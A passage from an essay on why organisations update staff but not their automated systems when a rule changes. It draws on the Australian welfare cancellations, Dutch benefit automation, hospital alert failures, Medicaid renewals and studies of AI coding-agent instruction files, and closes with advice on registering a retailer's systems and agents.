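Another 45 people lost their payments under a different provision, section 42AM, which lets the agencies cancel a payment when a suspended job seeker does not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says that the 45 were cancelled automatically, and wrongly, after "the Secretary's decision to pause cancellations", which could mean the July pause or the September one. Using DEWR's published data, the consulting firm Deloitte counts 45 cancellations between October and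 December 2024 in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025). These are probably the same 45, in which case the computer was still cancelling payments after officials had decided to stop both kinds of cancellation. Adding them to the 964 gives 1,009, which is where press reports of "more than 1,000" people come from.

### An unstable system and a missing safeguard

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the whole framework, including whether its policies, business rules and software followed the law. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's summary, Deloitte found that the computer system had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the legislation. Deloitte could give no assurance about the system's decisions. It describes its work as advisory, not as a formal audit, and it mostly did not verify what DEWR told it. This limitation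 matters less because DEWR largely agreed with the findings, acknowledging in its reply to the Ombudsman that neither the original framework nor the 2022 changes had been translated well enough into decisions and software.

Some of the instability came from ordinary programming faults. Two faults, one of which followed an earlier policy change in December 2020, kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. The repairs then caused a third fault, which affected another 73 people. Brookes reported in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that DEWR has repaid more than A$1.2 million to 1,280 people because of such faults. These faults were separate from the unlawful cancellations, in which the software did what its designers had specified, but they explain why nobody could simply add a step to the program and switch it back on.

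Parliament had anticipated some of this danger. The same Act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules on fairness, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility in online employment services. DEWR's draft included quality assurance for automated processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought that these safeguards, properly developed, could have reduced the risk of the error. DEWR worked on drafts during 2022 and 2023, then put them aside after the Robodebt report so that they would fit a government-wide policy on automation. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later. The agencies had therefore overlooked the change to "may", and DEWR had knowingly postponed the framework required by the same Act.

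### Repayment and repair

In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law, and he made seven recommendations. He recommended that DEWR not resume the cancellations until it had fixed the errors, and that it finally issue the Digital Protections Framework. Staff should have yearly training in how to use discretion. The agencies should check continually that the system follows the law, plan for errors that affect many people, and correct them quickly. He also asked for a one-page guide for everyone involved in drafting a law, listing who must make sure that the automated systems comply.

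The agencies accepted all of this and have since turned the one-page guide into a joint protocol. The protocol fills a gap, since in 2021 each team could assume that the automation was another team's responsibility. It is less clear whether it would have prevented this failure, because Services Australia raised the question in 2021 and dropped it when DEWR offered reassurance.

Compensation raised the question of what would have happened under the new rule. DEWR decided to pay only those who would have kept their benefits if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended payment for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80. That is about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks' benefit. The 651 also tell against DEWR's original belief. By its own test, about two-thirds of these people should have kept their payments, which is hard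 to reconcile with an amendment that only described existing practice. (The reviewers were working from old records and may have given people the benefit of the doubt.)

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair. DEWR asked 361 people for more information before it would consider paying them, and only 54 replied. Some would have had to reconstruct events from more than three years earlier to prove that the agencies' mistake had harmed them. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. The Ombudsman thought the agencies should have invited people at the start to describe all their losses, including stress, and taken these into account when deciding how much to pay.

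In its December 2025 budget update, the government set aside A$44 million for system repairs, compensation and, above all, human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). It plans to bring practice into line with the law Parliament passed in 2022, and has not proposed restoring "must" to the law.

Two other parts of the framework, cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work, restarted on 26 October 2026 (DEWR, 2026). The Digital Protections Framework was still not in force. DEWR had consulted the public on a draft in September and was considering the responses. Welfare groups objected to the restart. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) put the number of cancellations under the returning rules at more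 than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. Economic Justice Australia, an allied advocacy group, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally, far more than the 964 cases the Ombudsman investigated.

Cancellations under section 42AF(2) have been on hold for 29 months. Duggan (2026), in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with people involved in the key decisions. Duggan, DEWR's secretary, had told a Senate committee in June that the delay was due to the need to change the software, the procedures and the training of decision-makers, Shepparton News reported. In 2022 the agencies had changed none of the three. Although the unlawful cancellations under this section have stopped, the lag continues. Almost 56 months after the law changed, the system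 has yet to cancel a payment under the new rule.

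## Why machines are left out when staff are told

Automation once seemed to solve the problem of directives weakening on their way to the frontline. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, wrote that, thanks to computers, "the implementation of the law has virtually been perfected" in some large Dutch agencies. Fatigue and sympathy for a customer don't affect a program. If Bovens and Zouridis were right, leaders should worry about whether their staff will carry out a directive and trust their machines to do so.

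### From case managers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis wrote about agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed laws, and made no claim about teaching, nursing or policing. They distinguished three types of agency.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Keeps records | Assesses cases alongside staff | Decides cases and runs the process |
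| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Who matters most | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion the law leaves to officials | Ample | Little | None |

Dutch student grants went through all three stages. Officials once knew many applicants personally and could give a girl less money because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff typed in the application forms and the computer made the decisions. By the late 1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the remaining staff maintained the system or answered questions and complaints.

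The case for automation was that prejudice and whim had gone. Bovens and Zouridis also cited research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. (Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much.)

But this argument is about how faithfully a program applies the rule it contains. A refund engine that gives every customer 60 days is consistent even after the board has cut the window to 30. Both of the Dutch agencies in the article also received a new law at about the time the computer took over, so the law and the program started together. The article barely discusses what happens when the law is next amended. The main problem it identifies is that discretion had moved to the designers, who had to decide what vague terms meant. An administrative court rejected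 the way they had programmed students' travel expenses.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) examines Dutch child benefit, where the computer made 77% of initial decisions in 2014, and income tax, where it decided about 90% of 11 million returns a year. The researchers thought automation had made such agencies fairer and more efficient in many respects, but in both cases the decision rules were almost untraceable. Programmers had added to the old software for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. An agency that can't find a rule in its own software will have trouble amending it on time.

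There are at least five possible explanations for why a change reaches staff but not the machine: the announcement goes only to people, nobody is responsible for the machine's copy of the rule, the necessary knowledge is divided among teams, software is expensive to change, and a machine doesn't ask questions. These explanations overlap, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Announcements that only people receive

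Meetings and training sessions can inform staff of a policy change, but they don't update a refund engine, and the people who maintain it may work far from the policy discussion. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, managers deliberately housed a small group of software developers in a separate building within walking distance so that they could work on their own ideas. The developers regularly proposed improvements, and managers decided which to adopt. This arrangement may be a good way to get new applications, but it doesn't ensure that developers hear about legal amendments.

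Automation can also remove the conversations through which such news used to spread. Jorna and Wagenaar, as summarised by Zouridis and colleagues, found that computer systems cut personal ties between frontline work and the lawyers, policy staff and managers around it. Reports, work instructions and management information systems took their place. Managers at the British utility, by contrast, worked out what their restructuring meant largely by talking to one another.

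Software projects offer some indirect evidence that the channel matters. Many now contain files of standing instructions for AI agents that write code. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined the recorded changes to 448 of these files. For CLAUDE.md, the file that Anthropic's coding agent reads, 65% of updates came in the same batch of changes as an edit to the project's code. A developer who is already changing the code has the instruction file close at hand. But this figure covers only the updates that developers made, not the code changes that should have prompted an update and didn't.

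This explanation also doesn't fit the Australian case, because the agencies had not told their staff about the new discretion either. It fits the retailer much better, but that is a reason to be careful, because the clearest example of an announcement that reached staff but not a machine is hypothetical.

### A copy of the rule that nobody looks after

Hospitals use software that alerts doctors when a patient may need a test or a different drug. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) investigates four failures of such software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. When the drug's internal code changed in another system, the alert kept looking for the old code. It still appeared for patients whose records contained that code, so the number of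 alerts fell gradually and nobody noticed. Another alert, for lead tests in two-year-olds, disappeared after someone accidentally edited its rule.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of these, 27 had seen at least one such malfunction, and about two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The survey was small and relied on memory. Nobody had changed a medical policy in the amiodarone case, but the case shows how a machine's copy of a rule can stop working when something elsewhere changes and nobody is responsible for keeping the two consistent.

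Most instruction files for AI agents have somebody who looks after them, at least informally, so the claim that nobody owns the copy is only partly right for agents. In Shanto and colleagues' sample, the typical file had a single contributor, and for AGENTS.md, a format that many coding agents share, the most active contributor made 96% of the changes on average. But a project may have several files. Among the more popular projects with any instruction file, 42% had files in more than one format. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and judged that 16% would lead agents to behave differently. Dawarich, a location-tracking application, told agents in one file to check the formatting of JavaScript with a tool called Prettier and in the other to use its rival, Biome. Some differences may be intentional, because half of the pairs applied to different parts of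 a project.

The person who maintains a file can also forget why a line is there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 software projects. Over a file's life, the number of instructions more than tripled on average. The longer an instruction had been there, the less likely anyone was to delete it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers removed instructions as they became outdated. Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's.

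Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding a line takes little effort, while deleting one safely requires knowing what it was for. Only 0.9% of the instructions came with a recorded reason. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were removed when somebody deleted most of a file at once, which requires no judgement about any particular line. Under his model, developers would never individually delete about three-quarters of instructions, though that figure depends on extending the observed pattern far into the future.

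In one experiment, a language model maintained another model's instructions over 51 rounds without seeing the full list of requirements. The instructions grew to about three times the necessary number when the model could not record its reasons, but ended only 1.4% above that number, and worked equally well, when it could. For a company's refund rules, the equivalent would be a note identifying the board decision behind each line. Without that note, an employee who sees "60 days" has good reason to leave it alone.

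### Teams that each know part of the answer

Naming an owner for each system doesn't help much if the error lies between two systems. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules, and software removes posts that match them. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to one of these banks. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported in *Colombian Police Cartoon* (2022) that 215 users appealed against the removal of their posts and 98% of them won. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

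People repeatedly decided these appeals correctly, but the error continued because each successful appeal restored one post and left in place the bank entry that had caused its removal. Anyone responsible for the bank who had counted the roughly 210 reversals would have had evidence that the entry itself was wrong. Meta had not changed its policy on cartoons, so this case concerns a reversed decision that was not applied to other posts, but the same gap would keep a new policy from reaching the system.

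Government agencies pass data along longer chains. In the Netherlands, a municipality registers a birth and passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer decides whether the parents get child benefit. The result goes to another agency, which begins preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. Zouridis and colleagues found that some systems could not delete a decision once they had converted it into a standard code and shared it. Staff could only attach a note saying it was wrong. An official who corrects a decision may therefore correct only the first of several copies.

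Divided knowledge also lay behind the Australian failure, by the agencies' own account, so this explanation deserves more weight than the missing announcement.

### What it costs to change software

Changing a program can take months, and the organisation may have to wait for the next release. Zouridis and colleagues report that Dutch agencies left some child benefit cases to officials because putting the law into code was too complicated or too expensive. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry had found that large systems take a long time to build, that policy keeps changing in the meantime, and that the systems can't stay flexible throughout.

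Federal rules require American states to renew people's Medicaid coverage automatically when existing data show that they qualify, and to check each person separately. Separate checks matter because children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents. In many states, however, the software checked whole households. If it could not renew a parent, it sent the family a form, and the children could lose their coverage too if nobody returned it.

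The requirement was years old, but until spring 2023 a pandemic measure stopped states from removing most people from Medicaid. In late August the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, told every state to look for the fault. By 21 September, 30 states had reported it, and the federal government expected nearly 500,000 people to regain coverage. Affected states had to stop the wrongful removals while they repaired their systems or found a workaround.

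Cost may explain the delay in repairing the systems, but the original error is harder to attribute to cost because about 20 states worked under the same federal rule and did not report the fault. Blaming the price of software would require evidence that the other 30 states knew about the error and put off paying for a repair.

Instruction files are a better test of whether time and money are the main obstacle, because changing one takes a minute and needs no programmer. If they were, developers should keep these files up to date. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that 73.8% of the AI configuration files examined had never changed after their first version. Only 217 of the study's 441 company repositories (stores that hold a project's code) contained any confirmed AI files, although other researchers have quoted the result as a finding about all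 441. The file histories covered about 14 months, up to February 2026.

Public projects look different. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examines 6,145 agent files, half of them no more than about four months old. *Agent READMEs* (2025) covers files for three coding tools, and *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers about 6,000 popular, active projects.

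| Study | Kind of project | Share of files with at least one later change |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Private, from 27 companies | 26% |
| Madatha | Public | 42% |
| Shanto and colleagues | Public, with work submitted by AI agents | 60% |
| *Agent READMEs* | Public | 59–67%, depending on the tool |
| Zarzycki | Public, popular and active | 82% of projects' instruction sets |

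Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The company sample included settings and reusable commands as well as written instructions, while Zarzycki treated a project's two main files as one set. Popular projects also have more people who might notice a mistake. The 73.8% should not be taken as the normal rate. The company figure is more relevant to a business only if the business's refund agent resembles a coding project, which nobody has established.

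The number of edits to a file doesn't show whether its rules are current. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that in 23% of 356 projects, an automatic checker found AI configuration files that referred to code that no longer existed. The checker would miss an outdated rule that didn't name any code.

Even well-staffed projects can take a while to correct outdated instructions for their agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes an agent instruction file at the database company Supabase that listed the wrong version of a programming library for 13 days after the company had upgraded. For 24 days, a file in the public repository for OpenAI's own coding agent included an instruction to update a document that somebody had already deleted. Somebody had to notice the outdated instruction before fixing it, and the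 edit itself can't have taken 24 days.

### A machine that does not ask

People notice a policy change when the old rule stops making sense to them or a colleague mentions a different one. Conventional software doesn't notice in either of these ways. When Dutch police and prosecutors handled speeding cases individually, a prosecutor could reduce a fine because a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis noted that neither the law nor the organisation allowed for this under the automated system.

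Somebody therefore has to notice and report the machine's errors. In *Clinical Decision Support Alert Malfunctions* (2018), Wright and colleagues classified 68 faulty hospital alerts and learned that most were found through user reports. This works when a doctor sees an absurd alert, but less well when an alert fails to appear, because the doctor would have to remember that one was due.

Developers who use AI agents also seem to depend on visible mistakes to prompt rule changes. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a survey in which 78% of developers said they had changed rules to correct an AI's errors, mostly by adding prohibitions. Shanto and colleagues studied files for GitHub's coding agent and found that 48% of updates followed recent agent work that had failed or needed heavy review. A refund that only the old policy allowed looks ordinary, so it is unlikely to prompt a correction.

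An AI agent can at least ask a question. In Xu and Wu's experiment, one coding agent pointed out a conflict between its instructions and the project's code in 79 of 80 runs, though it mostly followed the outdated instructions anyway. An organisation can therefore decide whether an agent should ask about such conflicts and who will read its questions.

But asking requires some sign that there is something to ask about. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies cases in which the agent cannot see the facts that determine whether an action violates policy. In one example, a user asks an office assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only personnel staff and management may see. The file list doesn't show this restriction, so the agent sends all three.

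Wu and Gong gave five language models 60 such requests each, along with 60 harmless ones. The models broke the policy in 286 of the 300 risky cases. When they added the general policy rules to the models' instructions, the number fell to 122, or 41%. The best model still broke the policy in 25% of its risky cases and the worst in 85%. The models could learn from the rules that some documents were confidential, but not which ones.

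A separate program with access to the missing facts checked each proposed action against records of who could receive what, and it classified 93% of the runs correctly. A filter that read only the visible text classified 69% correctly.

The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary offices. Wu and Gong hid the facts on purpose, and their standard instructions told the agents to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions. Newer models have also appeared since. But even a perfect model would have trouble when the facts it needs are missing. Suppose the retailer gives its email agent the new policy, including the exception for gifts, but the order records don't show which purchases were gifts. The agent can't apply the exception. A shop assistant with the same records could recognize a gift by its wrapping paper.

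### Whether organisations skip their machines systematically

Leaders can change a machine quickly when they want a particular result from it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Risk Classification Assessment scored people the agency had arrested and recommended detention or release. President Trump ordered stricter enforcement in January 2017, and Reuters later reported that the agency altered the software that year so that it no longer recommended release for anyone.

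According to figures from a lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union, the agency's New York office released about 47% of the people it rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% from then until September 2019. The agency had included its software in the policy change, but that can't explain the whole drop, because officers could overrule the software and also knew what their leaders wanted.

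Most of the five obstacles were missing here. One agency controlled one national tool, and its leaders knew they could not get the result they wanted without changing it. Removing an option did not require new data or the definition of a vague term. Under those conditions, software may well be easier to redirect than thousands of officers, as Bovens and Zouridis would have predicted.

The available evidence shows that organisations sometimes fail to update their automated systems when policy changes, and that the consequences can last for months or years. It does not show that this failure is systematic. The Australian, Medicaid, hospital and Meta cases became public because something had gone wrong. Routine updates, such as the new food-assistance amounts that American states load into their systems every year, do not prompt ombudsman reports when they happen on time.

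This selection could even make software look less reliable than staff training when the opposite is true. An agency might make 200 rule changes a year and leave two out of its software and ten out of its staff training. The software errors affect every matching case in the same way, so lawyers can identify the victims and an investigator can count them. The training errors vary from office to office and look like individual mistakes. Anyone who read only the investigations would conclude that machines were the weak point, although the training had missed five times as many changes.

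None of the studies described here compares how quickly the same change reaches staff and machines. The closest is Madatha's comparison of two kinds of file that machines read, which doesn't cover staff. Agent instruction files changed a median of 0.4 times a month, compared with 0.6 for the scripts that automatically build and test software. One possible reason is that an outdated script often stops with an error, while an agent with an outdated instruction keeps running.

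A proper test would list all of an organisation's rule changes, including those that caused no problems, and measure how long staff and machines deciding the same kind of case each took to apply them. The retailer could do this with its refund records, which would show when staff and machines each began refusing refunds under the 30-day rule.

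## Finding every system that applies the old rule

The retailer can change only the systems it knows about. Somebody has to find everything that applies the 60-day window, preferably before the board votes, because what they find may affect the decision. Suppose the contractor needs ten weeks to alter its software. If the board learns this in January, it can pick a later date or a simpler rule. By 1 March it will have already announced the change, and a contractor that starts then can't deliver it until 10 May.

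### Starting from the rule

Technology departments usually keep a list of systems, and purchasing departments a list of contracts, but neither list shows which entries contain the refund window. A list for managing a policy change should start with the rule and name everything that applies it, including programs, contractors, copies of documents and AI agents. Each entry should include exactly where the rule is stored, the decision it came from, how long a change takes, which systems receive the results, and an owner.

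A good first step is for an employee to take a random sample of 200 recent refund requests and trace each one to the person or program that decided it. A decision that nobody can explain suggests that a system is missing from the list. A sample of this size has an 87% chance of including a system that handles 1% of requests, but only an 18% chance of including one that handles 0.1%, so it is worth also drawing some cases from every shop, web page and postal address that accepts returns.

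A text search can find copies of the old rule that the sample missed. It should cover code, settings, agents' instructions, help pages and letter templates, and the search terms should include "60 days", "sixty" and "two months". They should also include 5,184,000, the number of seconds in 60 days, because programmers sometimes store periods in seconds. A text search won't find a tendency that a developer trained into a model.

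Contractors are easier to find if the organisation keeps all its contracts in one place. The Dutch health ministry merged its several contract registers in 2025, according to *Verantwoordingsonderzoek VWS* by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office. The ministry now has an overview of its purchasing contracts, but somebody would still have to read them to learn which contractors apply a particular rule.

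The same audit found that the ministry had no complete overview of its own processes. It had written few of them down, so it was not always clear who owned each one. The audit covered financial management, not software, but a list of systems would have the same problem. Each entry should therefore name a person rather than a department, and a deputy to cover that person's holidays.

### Systems that reuse another system's answer

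Some systems, like the later ones in the Dutch child benefit chain, never apply the rule themselves but depend on one that does. *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems* (Pel, 2022), a master's thesis based partly on interviews with officials and benefit recipients, describes another such link. If UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, changes its insurance records, the tax authority has to change its systems too. The two agencies also define "day wage" differently.

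One recipient told Pel that after they started working more hours a week, both agencies took money back. The double recovery turned out to be wrong, but by then the person was already in debt restructuring. Pel also reports that nobody had an overview of the data flowing between agencies, or a record of who last updated an item and why. Such cases show why a list limited to one organisation's own systems is too short, though a dozen or so interviews can't establish how common they are.

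To trace the links between systems, the person building the list asks each owner who receives their system's results, then asks the recipients the same question, and continues until no new names appear. It also helps to ask each owner which systems theirs reads from. If only one side mentions a link, the other side probably doesn't know about it.

At the retailer, this turns up a loyalty scheme that lets customers spend a purchase's points from day 61, when they can no longer return the purchase. If the scheme reads the last return date from the refund engine, correcting the engine will also correct the scheme. If it stores its own "61", customers will wait 30 days longer than necessary for their points, and a search for "60 days" would not have found the scheme.

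### What governments ask before passing a law

Ministries have the same task on a larger scale. Several European governments and the EU require officials to consider a rule's practical consequences while it is still a draft.

| Routine | Who answers | When | Can the answer stop a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark: digital-ready legislation | The ministry drafting the bill, with comments from a central secretariat | From the first political proposal, in principle | No. Ministries can disregard the advice |
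| Netherlands: implementation test (*uitvoeringstoets*) | The agencies that will carry out the law | While the ministry prepares the bill | No, though ministries have changed bills that agencies called unworkable |
| Germany: Digitalcheck | The ministry drafting the bill, with a review by an independent council | During drafting, with the paperwork as the last step | No |
| EU: interoperability assessment | The public body setting the requirement | Before it decides | No |

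All the parties in Denmark's parliament agreed in January 2018 that new bills should be suitable for digital administration. Ministries must assess what a bill means for existing IT systems, whether it needs new ones, and whether this puts the starting date at risk. The assessment is compulsory and should run from the first political proposal to the final bill, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *What is digital-ready legislation?*

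In practice, officials tend to identify a bill's effects late. The Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) found that three-quarters of the senior officials interviewed had been unable to identify the effects early. Politicians had often settled the main points before officials drafted a bill. The agency's secretariat commented on 218 of 519 bills over two parliamentary sessions. Ministries adopted its recommendations in full in more than a third of the cases reviewed and ignored them in about a quarter.

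The agency was evaluating its own work, and the percentages suggest that it interviewed only seven or eight senior officials. Still, they had little reason to exaggerate their failures, and 63% said that their ministry had never systematically reviewed its existing laws. That is a serious gap for anyone looking for stale rules, because a new bill usually amends an old law that already has software built around it. (There is also a debate about whether drafting laws for computers leaves officials too little discretion, which Gøtze (2024) takes up.)

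In the Netherlands, the agencies that will apply a law write the test themselves. Tests by the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, have standard headings for system changes, the risk of disruption, costs and staff. The Belastingdienst (2026) tested a proposal to abolish one reporting duty and concluded that it was workable, required minimal system changes and could start on 1 January 2027. The same kind of answer from the owner of the refund engine would help the retailer's board.

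An agency's answer can affect timing even when the law is workable. UWV warned in its *Integrale uitvoeringstoets herijking handhavingsinstrumentarium Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid, boetebesluit en maatregelenbesluit* (2025) that a proposal on penalties would need scarce IT staff. UWV and the social affairs ministry regularly decide together which changes those staff will work on.

The Algemene Rekenkamer examined 33 health laws and orders that were likely to affect such agencies. For 21%, only some of the agencies concerned had done a test, and for another 9% none had. In the 55 tests that agencies did, they called 30% of the plans workable, 51% workable under conditions and 8% unworkable, and the ministry changed the bills in the last group. Tests also go out of date. For two bills, two and a half to four and a half years passed between the test and the law's publication, long enough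 for an agency to have replaced the system it described.

The agencies that a ministry fails to consult are often ones it does not supervise. Two laws from the social affairs ministry, one of which introduced a minimum hourly wage, substantially affected the regional care offices that handle payments from personal care budgets. These offices answer to the health ministry, and they told auditors from the Algemene Rekenkamer that nobody had asked them for a test. The social affairs ministry replied that its role in the wage law was limited because members of parliament had proposed it, and that the health ministry had consulted the offices on the other law. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek SZW*, the auditors' report, still concluded that the social affairs ministry does not manage tests by bodies outside its supervision. The minister has promised to improve this.

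A committee of the Dutch Senate noticed the same gap. A letter from its chair, *Brief van de voorzitter van de vaste commissie voor Binnenlandse Zaken* (Lagas, 2025), presented eleven improvements, including that ministries should consult agencies further down the chain and that every test should cover digital feasibility. The committee also suggested considering a "red card" that an agency could use, as a last resort, against a law it could not carry out. The government supported tests for new bills where they were appropriate, but its reply contained no new commitments, according to an internal memo from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025). The Senate then asked whether the memorandum accompanying each bill could name every agency the bill affects. If ministries did this, they would publish part of a rule-to-system list.

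A test's usefulness also depends on how accurate its answers are. Pel reports that some tests make a law look easier to carry out than frontline staff believe it is.

German ministries complete the Digitalcheck far more consistently. They did so for 92% and 88% of proposals in the two years to June 2025, according to the *Jahresbericht 2025 des Nationalen Normenkontrollrates* (2025), the annual report of the council that reviews draft laws. But the council complained that ministries should use the check while designing a law, rather than as a list to tick off at the end. In each year it had less than five days to review more than a fifth of proposals. It also wants ministries to draw how a rule will work, for example as a decision tree. They did this for 37% and then 22% of the proposals with a digital element. Such a drawing would help identify the systems that apply a rule, because a person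 or a system has to carry out each step it shows.

Ministries still record the result in what the official form, Digitalcheck's *Dokumentation der Digitaltauglichkeit* (2026), calls a "formal, last step". A ministry may have considered its systems months earlier, or only when it filled in the form.

The Interoperable Europe Act, an EU regulation from 2024, covers a narrower set of cases. Since January 2025, public bodies have had to assess new binding requirements that affect digital services across borders and publish the result. They can still adopt a requirement after a poor assessment. German officials have looked for ways to combine this assessment with the Digitalcheck, and Heider (2025), in *Die EU-Interoperabilitätsbewertung*, explained how the Digitalcheck could help. The EU assessment might reveal that a foreign agency relies on the data a law is about to change, but it would not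 reveal a second copy of a rule inside one country's tax office.

Of these routines, the Dutch test comes closest to what the retailer needs, because the people who run the systems answer the questions about them. The German figures are better, but they mostly show that ministries filled in a form. The Dutch approach still depends on asking specific questions, as the Australian case showed. It is harder to offer only reassurance when asked for the name of each affected system, its owner and the earliest possible date.

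### Registers of AI agents

A company's list of systems often changes slowly because buying or building software requires money and approval, but an employee can set up an AI agent in an afternoon. Companies that use many agents therefore need a register that lists each agent's owner, its task, the tools it can use, the rules it applies and where it reads them. When the refund window changes, somebody can filter the register for "refunds" and write to the owners of those agents.

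The register is much more useful if each agent has its own account, which no person or other agent uses. The refund database then records which agent looked up an order or approved a payment. If three agents and a clerk share an account, the database shows only that someone in customer service did it.

Companies can adapt their existing procedure for opening and closing people's accounts to cover agents. A new employee normally gets access after the personnel department has recorded who they are and who manages them. The technology department can likewise refuse an agent an account until its owner has completed the register entry. If the agent later gets a new task, such as handling exchanges as well as refunds, the owner updates the entry before the agent gets the extra access. When the company retires the agent, someone closes its account, cancels its passwords, stops any scheduled runs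 and deletes its saved notes.

Giving an agent its own account makes it easier to trace, but also easier to abandon when its owner leaves. An agent that worked through the owner's personal account stops when the company closes that account, so people notice. An agent with its own account keeps deciding refunds, and nobody is left to update it when the rule changes. The leaving procedure for staff should include a search for agents in the person's name, and a manager should assign each one to somebody else before the last day. In the coding projects that Shanto and colleagues examined, a typical instruction file had only one contributor, so departures would probably often leave agents without an owner.

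### Agents that nobody registered

A register can go out of date if an owner changes where an agent reads the refund policy and forgets to update the entry. One remedy is to make entries expire unless their owners confirm them every six months. If an owner misses the deadline, the company warns them, then suspends the agent's account and sends its cases to staff until the owner confirms the entry. Owners may click "confirm" without looking, so it is better to make them copy in the refund window that the agent currently uses. An owner who has to type "60 days" in April has a fair chance of noticing that the figure is out of date.

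Expiry dates don't help with agents that were never registered. A shop assistant who is tired of writing the same email may paste the returns policy into an AI tool and have it draft her replies. She is unlikely to think of this as a system, and she may expect to get in trouble if she reports it.

The company can look for such agents in its access logs, which record which account opened which data and when. It can list every account that read or changed refund records in the past 90 days and compare those accounts with the register and the staff list. Any account that appears on neither needs an explanation. An agent working through an employee's account is harder to spot, but 300 lookups at three in the morning would be a clue. Bills and expense claims for AI services can reveal other agents.

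Logs also miss some systems. The assistant pasted the policy into her drafting tool, so the tool never opens the refund database and doesn't appear in its logs. The contractor keeps the records for its own system. Even when a log shows that an agent exists, it may not show which rule the agent applies, so someone still has to ask the agent's owner or give it a test case.

Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many agents are missing from both. Suppose the register has 40 agents and a search of the logs finds 30, including 24 that are in the register. The search found 60% of the registered agents. If it also found 60% of all agents, the company has about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that being on one list does not affect an agent's chance of being on the other,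 which is doubtful here because a tool like the assistant's would be missing from both. The true number is therefore probably above 50.

Rules against unregistered agents may encourage people to hide them. It probably helps more to make registration quick, promise not to punish late entries, and offer something in return. For example, the company could give registered agents access to a maintained copy of the returns policy, so the assistant wouldn't have to paste in a new version each time.

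### The retailer's list

After the searches, the retailer's list for the refund window has six entries. Suppose the board now sends its email to every employee, not only shop staff and their managers.

| System | What it does with the 60-day window | Owner | Does the owner get the email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund engine | Approves or refuses claims | A programmer in the technology department | Yes |
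| Website chatbot | Tells customers whether they are in time | The web manager | Yes |
| Email agent | Decides requests that arrive by email | The customer service manager | Yes |
| Contractor's system | Decides returns sent by post | A project manager at the contractor | **No** |
| Loyalty scheme | Releases points on day 61 | The marketing manager | Yes |
| Shop assistant's drafting tool | Writes replies to customers | The assistant | Yes |

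The owner of the contractor's system doesn't get the email, because they don't work for the retailer. The other five owners do, but some of them may not connect the change with their systems. The marketing manager, for example, could read the email without thinking of loyalty points. With the list, the retailer can ask her to replace 61 with 31 for purchases made from 1 March.

The request to the contractor has to go through whoever manages the contract, and the retailer may have to pay for the work. If nobody sends the request, and the contractor handles a quarter of the late requests that machines decide, then by 30 April its system will be approving 42 refunds a day that the board meant to refuse.

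## Writing the new rule so that a machine can apply it

The retailer now knows whom to write to. The easiest thing to send them is the email that went to staff:

> From 1 March, customers have 30 days to return a purchase instead of 60. Managers may make exceptions for gifts. Please make sure your team knows about this before the weekend.

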